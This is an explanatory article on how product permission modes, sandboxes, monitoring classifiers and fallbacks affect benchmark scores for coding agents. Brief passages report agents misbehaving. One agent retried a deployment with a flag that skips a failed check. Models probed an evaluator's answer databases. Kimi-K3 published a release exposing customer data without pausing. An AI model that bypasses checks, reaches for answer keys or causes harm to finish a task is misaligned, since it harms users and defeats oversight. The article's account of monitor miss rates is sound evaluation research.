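# How permission layers and built-in safeguards in AI products affect capability scores

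## What does a score measure when a model is tested inside a product?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and checking the results until it finishes or runs out of time. Companies sell agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and repair software on a customer's own computer. An agent that can run any command can also delete a database or leak a password, so vendors build in safeguards. Some require a person's approval before an action goes ahead. Others block access to parts of the machine, or screen requests for subjects such as malware and dangerous biology.

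Developers, customers and outside testers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Leaderboards usually list the score beside a model's name. But a safeguard can stop an agent partway through a task the model could have finished, and many benchmarks then count a failure, just as they would if the model had not known what to do.

### How an agent benchmark works

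A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can write a request to run a command, but other software has to run it. That software, called the harness, gives the model its instructions and tools, runs its actions in a loop and returns the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula, agent = model + harness, and notes that the field has not settled on these terms. Some people use "scaffold" for all of this software, while others use it only for the prompt and the tool descriptions. Who supplies the harness matters most for interpreting scores. A product harness is one that a vendor ships to customers, such as Claude Code or Codex. An evaluator scaffold is a harness that a tester builds or chooses for evaluations.

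Most of the remaining terms appear in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a definition of success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers often run several because a model's output varies between attempts. A grader is the logic that scores a trial. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, the agent receives a real bug report from a public Python project, and the grader runs the project's tests. The agent passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. Terminal-Bench sets longer command-line tasks, such as building the Linux kernel from source. A limit on time, steps or tokens (the word fragments vendors use to meter text) ends a trial that runs too long. The headline score is usually the share of tasks the agent passes on the first attempt.

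Graders of this kind check the code as it is when the agent stops. If part of the work is missing, the tests fail, and the score does not reflect why it is missing.

### One task from request to grade

Anthropic gives the example of an invented coding task in which a login system lets people in when the password field is empty, and an agent must fix the flaw. Two tests check the fix, one with an empty password and one with a null value, and the code must reject both. A tester could give this task to a commercial coding agent and leave it to work alone.

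The product harness gives the model the instructions, the request and a list of tools, and the model can use only the tools on that list. Claude Code's customers can write rules that forbid a tool by name, and according to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, such a rule hides the tool from the model. If the rule covers the command line, the model can still edit the login code but cannot run it to check the repair.

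The harness then sends the text to the vendor's endpoint, the address on the vendor's servers where the model answers requests. There, a separate system called a safety classifier may screen the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and block a response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its recent Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models all have classifiers, which cover cyber harm among other categories. Anthropic acknowledges that benign security work can trigger the cyber harm category, so a benign request about an authentication bypass could be blocked. When the classifier fires before the model has written anything, the endpoint returns a technically successful reply with no content and a code marking it as a refusal. The classifier can also cut off an answer partway through. Both are provider blocks, meaning that the vendor's classifier stops the request or the response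 regardless of what the model would have done. Some customers set up a fallback, which passes the blocked request to another, usually weaker, model.

If the request gets past the classifier, the model itself may decline it. This is a model refusal, and it comes from the model's training, not from a separate system. It is easy to confuse with a classifier block because, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) point out in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, both carry the same refusal code on Anthropic's endpoint. Another field names the category of the classifier that fired, but Anthropic leaves it empty when a refusal fits none of the named categories, so a log does not always show which of the two happened.

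Suppose the model finds the faulty line, changes it and asks to run the project's tests. The permission layer is the part of the harness that determines whether this action runs, is refused or waits for a person's approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a request to run a test suite brings up a prompt, which a person at the keyboard would very probably accept. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of such prompts. But usually nobody is at the keyboard during a benchmark run. According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, an unattended run in the latest versions of Claude Code starts in Manual mode unless the operator chooses another, and the harness denies every call that needs approval unless a rule or program approves it.

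An approved command still runs inside whatever sandbox the product applies, which limits the files, networks and programs an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default Codex on a customer's machine has no network access and can write only within the current workspace. Test runners and package managers that the agent starts inherit those limits. If the login project's tests depend on a library that isn't installed, they fail unless someone approves the download.

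All of this uses up the trial's allowance of steps and tokens, as does any other route the model tries after a denial. When the trial ends, the grader runs its two tests. If the agent wrote a correct repair without running the code, the block does not affect the result. If the first version contained a bug that a test run would have exposed, the block has turned a pass into a fail. Anthropic's example also includes an optional grader that requires the agent to have run the tests, and under that rule even a correct repair could fail.

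The final score does not show these events. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, warns that a refusal typically scores zero, which is indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task. Testers can find the cause in the log.

### Where each layer sits

Whether a layer affects a score depends on where the tester connects to the system.

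| Layer | Where it sits | What happens when a tester builds a scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Harness | The tester writes a new one |
| Permission layer | Product harness | It disappears, unless the tester adds one |
| Product sandbox | The machine that runs the agent's commands, under the product's settings | The tester's own containment takes its place |
| Safety classifier | Usually the vendor's endpoint | It stays |
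| Fallback | Endpoint or harness | The tester chooses whether to use it |
| Model refusal | The trained model | It stays |

Approval prompts and product tool limits apply only when the model runs inside the product. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so they don't apply when a tester sends requests to the endpoint from a custom scaffold. Provider classifiers are harder to avoid because the scaffold still has to call the vendor's servers to reach the model.

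When a safety classifier blocked a prompt to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the result depended on the harness. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, most testers used the programming interface, where a flagged prompt was refused outright unless the tester had switched on a fallback. In Claude Code, a flagged prompt went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Only the vendor can remove such a classifier. Anthropic does so in some areas for approved customers, who receive the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5.

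In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. This review is part of the permission layer, even though Anthropic can run it on its own servers like an endpoint classifier. It happens only when the scaffold requests it, as Claude Code does.

A tester can also keep the product harness and switch off its controls. Codex has a single setting that removes both approvals and the sandbox. When the Codex sandbox will not work inside a container, OpenAI suggests using this setting there and letting the container provide the isolation. The agent then works without interruptions, but the restrictions the tester sets on the container can still lower its score. For example, a container without network access blocks the download of the missing library just as Codex's own sandbox does.

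### Three quantities behind one number

A confound is something that changes along with the thing being measured, so that people mistake its effect for that thing's effect. In a hypothetical test of two models on a hundred tasks, the first could solve 70, but the tester runs it unattended inside a product, where denied commands make it fail ten of them, and records 60. The second solves 65 in a scaffold with no permission layer. The second model ranks higher, although the first is better at the tasks. The permission layer is the confound because the tester changed it along with the model.

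A model can score higher inside a product than in a standardized test scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software tasks, of 45.9% in a standardized evaluator scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. If safeguards were on in the Claude Code run and lowered the score, the rest of the product harness more than offset the loss. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found smaller differences when they ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the permission layer, because changing the harness also changes the prompts, the tools and the handling of long sessions.

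Zhang and colleagues write a score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. For a commercial model, the function should also include the endpoint, because a vendor can retune a classifier without changing M or H. A published score may therefore reflect the model, the harness, or the endpoint.

What the model can do is its capability, which nobody observes directly. The nearest estimate is an unrestricted score, the score with approval prompts, classifiers and product tool limits removed, while the tester's own containment stays. Even this will often come out too low. The model's own refusals remain in it, and a better scaffold might have brought out more. (Testers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance elicitation.)

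An as-served score measures the performance of the product or endpoint as customers receive it, with blocks and fallbacks counted. The score can include another model's work, but it is an accurate measure of what someone using the product will get.

If a tester's scaffold has no permission layer and no fallback, but calls an endpoint with classifiers, the score understates the model's ability and does not describe Claude Code or any other finished product. A tester can also easily mislabel a score. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded Fable 5's switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so a tester who did not search the logs could publish the two models' joint result as Fable 5's own.

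A company choosing a coding agent needs a score for the model as served, under settings like its own. If its administrators forbid network access, a score from an agent with an open connection overstates what the company's agent can do. This is a practical reason to follow the advice in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) that reports list the model's version, tool privileges, policy on retries and time limits, and execution environment.

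The as-served score misleads researchers who track whether models are getting better in a different way. If a vendor tightens a classifier between two releases, the score can fall even though the model is no less capable. If the vendor later loosens the classifier, the next model appears to improve sharply. Engineers face a milder form of this problem. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who see a benchmark score move by a few points without knowing why.

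Both the unrestricted score and the score inside the product help in judging how dangerous a model is. The unrestricted score is closer to what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, while the product score helps show what happens in ordinary use. The two can differ greatly. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments in which a model's measured tendency to break into computers outside its assignment could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with a research setup. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the drop, or how much of the drop would remain if someone ran the model without the product.

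## How do approval prompts and sandboxes stop an agent finishing a task?

Claude Code and Codex both let the operator choose how much the agent can do without asking. A task that a model passes under one setting can be impossible under another, so a score from either product depends partly on the setting the tester chose, or on the default if they chose none.

### What each mode allows

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six permission modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent can read files but needs approval for most edits, shell commands and network requests. The acceptEdits mode also lets it edit files in the working folder and run simple filesystem commands, such as creating or moving a folder. Plan mode blocks edits to the source code until someone approves the agent's plan. Auto mode sends the riskier actions to its reviewing model. The dontAsk mode refuses any action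 that would normally require an approval prompt, unless the operator approved it in advance. The bypassPermissions mode skips almost all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

Even in bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code applies rules that forbid a tool and stops commands that seem to delete the home directory or another critical folder. A run in this mode therefore only nearly meets the conditions for an unrestricted score.

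Codex has separate settings for its sandbox and its approval policy. OpenAI describes a read-only sandbox mode, a workspace-write mode that allows edits and routine commands inside the project, and a full-access mode with no limits. If the operator sets the approval policy to "never", Codex does what it can inside the sandbox without asking for approval.

| Setting | What the agent can do unasked | Other actions in an unattended run |
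|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Read files and run read-only commands | Claude Code denies them |
| Claude Code, auto | Read files, edit the project and run commands that pass review | Claude Code denies them |
| Claude Code, dontAsk | Read files and use tools the operator approved in advance | Claude Code denies them |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Almost everything | Claude Code denies them |
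| Codex, read-only, never asks | Read files | The sandbox stops them |
| Codex, workspace-write, never asks | Edit the workspace and run commands offline | The sandbox stops them |
| Codex, full access, never asks | Everything | None remain |

### When nobody is there to approve

Neither product can repair the login flaw in the earlier example when launched unattended without extra options. Claude Code's Manual mode denies both the edit and the test run. Codex's command for unattended work uses a read-only sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, so the agent can't change a file unless the tester adds an option. Both products would score close to zero on a benchmark of repair tasks run this way, and the tester would probably notice.

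Partial permissions are harder to spot because a weaker model would produce much the same results. In acceptEdits mode, an unattended agent can change the login code but cannot run the tests. It will still pass some tasks, mostly those where its first version is correct, and fail more of those that need several rounds of testing. Anthropic's example for automated checks lets the agent read files and run one test command, which is enough to diagnose a fault but not to repair it.

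The default permission mode can also change between versions. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.302, an unattended Claude Code run could start in auto mode if it did not fetch the company's feature flags, for example because the operator had turned off telemetry. From that version on, such a run starts in Manual mode. A tester who reran an old script on a newer version could therefore get much lower scores from the same model.

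Claude Code's Auto mode does not support older models such as Claude Opus 4.5. If a tester requests it for one of them, Claude Code starts in Manual mode instead. In an unattended comparison between Opus 4.5 and a newer model, the same command would let the newer model edit files but deny Opus 4.5's edits, making the improvement look far larger than it was.

An agent can try something else after a denial, but a prompt that waits for an answer can use up the rest of the trial. This might happen if a tester runs the interactive version from a script. Claude Code limits the wait for one kind of prompt. When the agent tries to delete a critical folder in auto or bypassPermissions mode, the terminal shows a two-minute countdown and then denies the command. After three unanswered prompts, which could take six minutes of the trial, it denies further attempts immediately.

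### Auto mode and its error rates

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the operator's own rules, then allows reads and most edits inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands that change something and requests to outside services, go to a classifier, which is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning.

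Claude Code normally gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither a hostile web page nor the agent's own arguments can lead the classifier to approve something dangerous. As a result, the classifier may lack the information that shows an action is harmless. For example, if an agent looks up a job's identifier and then cancels the job, the classifier cannot tell whether the identifier came from the lookup or the agent made it up.

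Anthropic measured the classifier's error rates when it ran on an older model, Sonnet 4.6. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere. All these rates are per action, not per run.

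The 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks matters more for a capability score, because a wrongful block can stop the agent from completing a harmless task. When the classifier misses a dangerous action, the agent loses no points and may gain some if the action was a shortcut. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a check and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

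### From one action to a whole run

A 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks can affect many runs because agents take many actions. If each action independently had a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a run of n actions would have a 1 − 0.996ⁿ chance of at least one wrongful block. That chance is 18% for 50 actions, 55% for 200, and 98% for 1,000.

The 55% figure depends on whether Anthropic's 10,000 tool calls include reads and most edits, which skip the classifier. Anthropic does not specify this. If they are not included, the calculation should count only the actions that the classifier reviews. In a run of 200 actions where the classifier reviews 60, the chance of at least one wrongful block would then be 21%.

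Wrongful blocks are also unlikely to be independent. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. Some runs will then have many blocks and others none. At the same average block rate, fewer than 55% of runs would have any blocks, but those runs would have more blocks to overcome.

The rate could be quite different on a benchmark, because Anthropic measured it on its employees' ordinary work. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the rules from the feature's launch. Agents could install packages that the project already listed, but this permission did not cover packages they chose themselves. The rules also blocked agents from running code they had copied from an outside repository earlier in the session, which is an ordinary step when a task involves building someone else's software.

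The current rules block commands that download and run code in one step, as well as connections to neighbouring containers that the agent did not start. The second rule would block a cybersecurity exercise whose target is in a neighbouring container. Another rule covers launching an autonomous agent without a sandbox or human approval. Anthropic applies it to evaluation harnesses too, so an AI research task could trigger it. A benchmark's instructions can lift some of these blocks, but only if they name both the action and the specific danger.

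### Why a block need not end the run

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code sends the agent a message with instructions to look for a safer path and not try to get around the restriction. According to Anthropic, an agent that is blocked by mistake has to retry only once and usually finds an alternative.

The score depends heavily on what recovery rate "usually" means. If the agent recovered from 90% of wrongful blocks, the share of 200-action runs with at least one unrecovered block would fall from 55% to about 8%, under the same assumption of independence. If it recovered from half, the share would be 33%. Both recovery rates are hypothetical because Anthropic gives no figure. A model that would otherwise pass 70% of such tasks would lose about 5 percentage points at the 90% recovery rate and 23 at the 50% rate.

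Some blocks are easy to recover from. Claude Code stops a command that deletes everything in a folder if the folder's name is stored in a variable, because an empty variable would turn it into a command to delete the whole disk. It also shows how to rewrite the command safely, so the agent loses only one step. An agent that has to reach a target in a neighbouring container has no safer alternative, so a block there probably makes it fail the task.

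Repeated blocks can end a run early, depending on the product and its version. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, an unattended run stopped after three denials in a row or 20 in total. According to the current documentation, Claude Code no longer stops the run at these thresholds. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, and these errors were independent, the chance that it would wrongly block any three consecutive actions would be about one in 16 million. Under the old rule, early endings would therefore have come mainly from clusters of false positives, or from agents that repeatedly tried something the classifier was right to block.

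Codex similarly has a separate agent review requests to go beyond the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, abort the turn, which is the agent's work on one user message. Many benchmarks send only one message, so an abort would probably end the trial. After a denial, Codex also tells the agent to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user, but in an unattended run there is nobody to answer.

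Auto-review should rarely get that far. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) presents it as an alternative to both frequent human approval and full access. OpenAI reports that auto-review approves around 99% of the actions it reviews and that Codex often recovers from a rejection. The remaining 1% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because it includes correct rejections and counts only requests to leave the sandbox, which are a small fraction of all actions. Auto-review does nothing if the tester has set the approval policy to "never", because Codex then makes no requests to review.

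### Sandboxes, network access and missing tools

When a sandbox blocks an action, the command starts and then fails, perhaps with a message that a server did not respond or a file is read-only. The agent may mistake the block for a fault in the project and spend several steps trying to fix it.

The effect of a network restriction can depend on when the agent needs access. According to OpenAI, Codex's cloud version can go online during setup to install packages the operator has specified, but the agent then works offline by default. Setup can install a library that the login project lists for its tests, but the agent can't download another one if it discovers halfway through that it needs it. Claude Code's sandbox also has no network access by default, but in auto mode the agent can name the sites a command needs. The classifier reviews them together with the command and, if it approves, opens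 those sites for that command only.

Operators can also limit which websites an agent can reach. Codex's optional network filter blocks every outside site the operator hasn't listed. It also blocks most local addresses by default, so an agent that builds a website and runs it on its own machine may be unable to open the page to check it.

In workspace-write mode, Codex can edit the project's code but can only read the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps the project's history, so it cannot commit its work without approval. This doesn't affect the score if the grader runs tests on the files as they are, as in SWE-bench Verified, but if the grader looks for a commit, an uncommitted repair fails even when it is correct.

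Switching off a sandbox can change other settings too. By default, Codex searches a stored index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, but with full access it searches the live web. A tester who removes the sandbox to measure its effect therefore also gives the agent newer information, possibly including published solutions to the benchmark. To avoid this, the tester has to set the search mode separately.

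The approval setting can also affect the model's decisions, because Codex tells the model which policy applies. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the model Kimi-K3 had to publish a software release that let anyone download internal files without logging in. The model recognized that this would expose sensitive customer data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that the "never" policy and the instruction to work autonomously ruled out asking, and it published the release. The same model stopped in another run with the same harness. Turning off approvals therefore removes the blocks and can also make a model less likely to stop on its own.

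Missing tools have the clearest effect. If the operator has marked a connected tool as required and it fails to start, an unattended Codex run ends with an error before the agent does any work. A short list of permitted commands does not always lower success rates much. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gave six models office tasks in imitation versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. One of its harnesses, OpenClaw, permitted only six shell commands unless someone approved an exception. When the models had full instructions for the services, their success rates in OpenClaw were within 6 percentage points of those in the vendors' own harnesses.

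This is weak evidence about permissions. The success rate was based on only 20 tasks, and the uncertainty was large. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw ran from 42% to 82%. The harnesses also differed in other ways, and Li and colleagues say they did not systematically vary sandboxing or permissions. Without the extra instructions, GPT-5.4 completed 30% of tasks in Codex and 1% in OpenClaw. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the tool descriptions built into Codex rather than to the short list of commands.

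### Limits that belong to the benchmark

Benchmarks also restrict agents, sometimes to keep scores valid. Li and colleagues stored the task files where the agent had no permission to read them, because the files contained the answers. All six models probed the evaluation system in some of their runs, for example by trying to open its databases. If a restriction like this lowers an agent's score, the agent should not have earned the lost points.

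Other tasks test whether the agent respects a limit. Feng and colleagues ask an agent to merge a code change whose required check always fails, and forbid it to alter the check, so the correct response is to stop.

A limit that applies equally to every system is part of the task, even if some models handle it better than others, but a limit that comes with one product confounds a comparison of models. A tester can distinguish the two by asking whether the limit would remain if the harness changed. A test container's lack of internet access would remain, but Codex's own network block would not.

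Evaluator scaffolds can also create uneven limits. Feng and colleagues gave every harness 15 minutes per user message, but also restricted one, Mini-SWE-agent, to 40 model calls on most tasks and 30 seconds per shell command. These extra limits were probably not severe, since Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher pass rate on harmless tasks in that harness than in any other.

### Confirmations in browsers and on the desktop

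Agents that browse the web or operate a computer by clicking and typing face approval requests at different points from coding agents. Codex's browser tool needs approval for each new website, so a research task involving ten new sites could produce ten requests. Auto-review can handle these, but OpenAI says requests to operate a desktop application still go directly to the user, even with Auto-review on. A fully unattended test of desktop tasks could therefore stall unless the tester arranges approval beforehand.

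Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent visit any URL the user named, but it blocks browser actions that could send page content, cookies or passwords to another site. Its classifier could therefore flag ordinary office tasks as leaks, such as copying an address from one website into a form on another.

For connected services such as email or file storage, a tool's description can require confirmation before the agent uses it. Codex always asks for approval before using a tool whose developer has marked it as destructive. Claude Code has a similar mark for tools that need a person's response, and in dontAsk mode it denies them even if the operator has approved them in advance. Tasks that involve deleting records may therefore fail in an unattended run, regardless of the model's ability. A coding agent can often get the same result with a different command, but a web agent may have only one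 site or button that works.

### How testers set the modes

For a fully unattended run inside a container, Anthropic suggests bypassPermissions, and this is how Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code. Their benchmark contains 212 coding tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a tool description that tells the agent to send out passwords. Each has a harmless twin that checks whether the model can do the underlying work. They tested 11 models in five harnesses:

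| Harness | Permission setting |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission checks off |
| Codex | Approvals and built-in sandbox off |
| OpenCode | Automatic approval for permitted tools |
| Mini-SWE-agent | No permission layer |
| Pi | No permission layer |

Each trial ran in a new container with outbound network access. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 passed 92.0% of the harmless versions of the tasks in all four attempts. On the hazardous versions, it caused harm at least once in 20.9% of cases. Feng and colleagues did not test the products' stricter modes and warn that these results do not describe them. They add that a test of those modes would have to account for the effects on both safety and task completion. A stricter mode could lower both of Opus 4.8's figures, and the experiment does not show which would fall more.

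Comparing two products would not show how much a strict mode lowers the pass rate either. Even with no approval prompts in any harness, Opus 4.8's pass rate on the harmless twins ranged from 83.5% in OpenCode to 95.3% in Mini-SWE-agent.

Testing a stricter mode also involves more than one setting. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it drops broad approval rules, such as one that allows every shell command, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a particular test. A tester who assumes the broad rules still apply will get more denials than expected. Describing the test environment in the settings reduces wrongful blocks but makes the product less like the default version customers get.

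The testing setup can also cause denials. Feng and colleagues recorded every exchange with the models through a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and the vendor. In auto mode, Anthropic's servers can return the classifier's verdict along with the model's response. Anthropic warns that Claude Code denies the action if a proxy cuts the response short or rewrites the verdict, and that it can stop the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Claude Code also blocks the action if a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request. A task with cybersecurity content could therefore fail at the review stage even if the vendor's classifiers allow the agent's requests.

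Logs can show at least some of the times an approval prompt or sandbox blocked an agent. Codex has an optional log, off by default, that OpenAI designed for audits. It records the sandbox and approval settings at the start of a session, whether each tool request went ahead, and whether a user or the configuration made that decision. A tester can use it to count the failed trials that contained a denial, but would still have to read those trials to find out whether the denial caused the failure.

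## How do refusals and safety classifiers enter a score?

When a permission layer denies a command, the agent can usually try a different one, but a refusal can end the trial because the harness receives no next action to run. A tester has to separate blocks by the vendor's classifier from refusals by the model itself to find out how much of the lost score the vendor could restore by removing the classifier.

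### Telling a provider block from a model refusal

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three outcomes. If a classifier intervenes, the response ends with a refusal code. If the model declines, it does so in ordinary text. If the input fails a validation check, Anthropic's endpoint returns an error. By this account, searching for the refusal code finds only classifier blocks, and someone has to read the replies to find the model's refusals. But according to Anthropic's June 2026 guide, both carry the code. Because the two documents conflict, a tester should search for the code, check its category, and also read the trials that end early without it.

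Other vendors mark their blocks differently. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested models from four vendors on biology tasks and had to sort the refusals in every run. They identified Anthropic's blocks by the refusal code, and OpenAI's and xAI's by searching the returned message for a fixed phrase. That search would fail if the vendor reworded the message. A judge model then read the remaining runs to find those where the model itself had declined.

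Refusals are also easy to miss in bulk testing. Anthropic's batch endpoint returns refused items with the status "succeeded". Testers who use the UK AISI's Inspect software can turn on an option that turns each refusal into an error and names its category. On its own, this option stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal, so testers also need a setting that lets the other trials continue.

### What the classifiers screen for

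Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists the subjects of the new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's output), and work that could speed up frontier AI development.

The cybersecurity screen has two stages. First, a probe checks all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. If the probe flags something as suspicious, a second language model, trained as a classifier, checks the conversation. The screen uses both results to determine whether to block.

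A probe on activations works only if the model is processing the text, yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* described flagged prompts as never reaching Fable 5. The safeguards can also flag a run long after the first prompt. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that allows 300 turns, they flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. Cybersecurity agent benchmarks consist of long agentic tasks, and Anthropic weighted the classifiers' training data toward such tasks because it sees them as the route to widespread abuse.

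After withdrawing and re-releasing Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of the security work that the classifiers should and should not block. They are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing by professionals. They should allow many low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, but they still block a large fraction of them. They should also allow benign work, such as repairing the login flaw in the earlier example. Breaking in through that flaw would be high-risk.

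Some benign work fails because Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that do not look clearly safe. It set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for previous models. On a benchmark of defensive security tasks, Fable 5 could therefore lose points that an older, weaker model would earn.

Anthropic also wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. If the classifiers work as intended, they will mostly block the hardest tasks on a vulnerability-finding benchmark, where a stronger model would have outscored other models.

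Block rates in ordinary use don't reliably predict block rates on benchmarks. In its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers general command-line work, Anthropic recorded a safety refusal and a fallback to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials.

A benchmark can trigger a classifier through the format of its prompts. One of Anthropic's current categories covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Common triggers include a scratchpad to fill in before answering and a "reasoning" field in a tool's input. Evaluators sometimes include these in a scaffold so that they can follow the agent's decisions. Such a scaffold could cause blocks on tasks about any subject. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, and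 the remedy is to reword the prompt.

### What a block does on each surface

The effect of a cybersecurity flag on Fable 5 depends on how the tester accesses the model, as the table shows. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation for its programming interface (API) and its *Model configuration* for Claude Code.

| How the tester runs Fable 5 | Result of the flag | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
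| API, default settings | A refusal and no answer | A refusal code and usually a category |
| API, fallback switched on | Another Claude model answers | The name of the model that answered and a marker at the handoff |
| API, batch | A refusal, with no automatic fallback | A "succeeded" result with a refusal code |
| Claude Code, default settings | Opus 4.8 takes over the session | A separate event for the switch |
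| Claude Code, unattended, set to ask before switching | The turn ends | A refusal |

A plain evaluator scaffold on the API can therefore score lower than Claude Code with the same model. For example, if a classifier blocked 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and Fable 5 solved 80% of the others, the plain scaffold would score 64. If Opus 4.8 then solved 70% of the blocked tasks in Claude Code, the product would score 78. The gap can be larger in practice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% with fallback and 56% with refusals counted as failures.

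Claude Code now chooses the replacement model by subject. For Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 5 has its own biology classifiers and no biology fallback, so a biology request that is flagged again there is refused.

After a flag switches a Claude Code session to an older model, the session stays on that model until someone changes it back. Nobody does so in an unattended trial, so one early flag can leave the rest of the work to the older model. Even the first request can be flagged, because Claude Code sends the project's instructions file and version-control status along with the task. Anthropic warns that this context alone can trip a classifier if the repository contains security or biology material. The older model may then do all the work in a trial labeled "Fable 5".

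The replacement model keeps the flagged request's effort level, which controls how much it reasons. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Opus 4.8 to high, so Opus 4.8 runs at medium when it takes over from a default Opus 5.5 session. Its published scores may therefore overstate its performance there.

After a fallback on the API, Anthropic's servers keep a record for about an hour of which model answered the conversation, and they send later turns straight to that model. These turns have no handoff marker, because no model declined them. A tester who counts markers will therefore miss some of the older model's responses, and has to check which model each response names. The servers identify a conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its earlier text. If the match depends only on the text, two trials of the same task could share a record, and a block in one would determine which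 model attempts the other.

### Refusals on routine biology

The 107 tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal consist of 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional requests that conceal a hazard. Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times on every task. Of the 5,136 runs, 4,627 produced a result they could score.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both. A system that refused 74% of the tasks in a capability benchmark of similar routine tasks could score at most 26%, however good the model was. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because Wintermute and colleagues counted runs with no usable output as not blocked. They also caution that even an ideal agent might refuse some routine tasks, so the rates measure how strict a system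 is rather than how often it errs.

Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. The two refusal rates were strongly correlated across combinations, at 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to wording, since the routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning words. Two equally difficult biology benchmarks could therefore produce different scores because one uses more alarming vocabulary.

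Most refusals were provider blocks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter stopped 40% of routine attempts, and the model itself declined 4%, or about one in 15 of the attempts that reached it. Without the filter, the model would probably decline some of the blocked attempts too, so the score would rise by less than the filter's block rate suggests.

The instructions also affected the two layers differently. In one test, GPT-5.5 had only to judge whether each routine task should go ahead, not perform it. The filter again blocked 40%, but the model's own refusals rose to 20%. A tester who adds a safety reminder to a prompt could similarly lower a score without any change by the vendor.

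Wintermute and colleagues ran four Claude models in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 in Codex. They also ran all six models in Pi, a harness with no permission layer, but draw no conclusion about the effect of the harness. LatchBio, whose researchers helped write the benchmark, later reported a comparison of harnesses for Fable 5.1.

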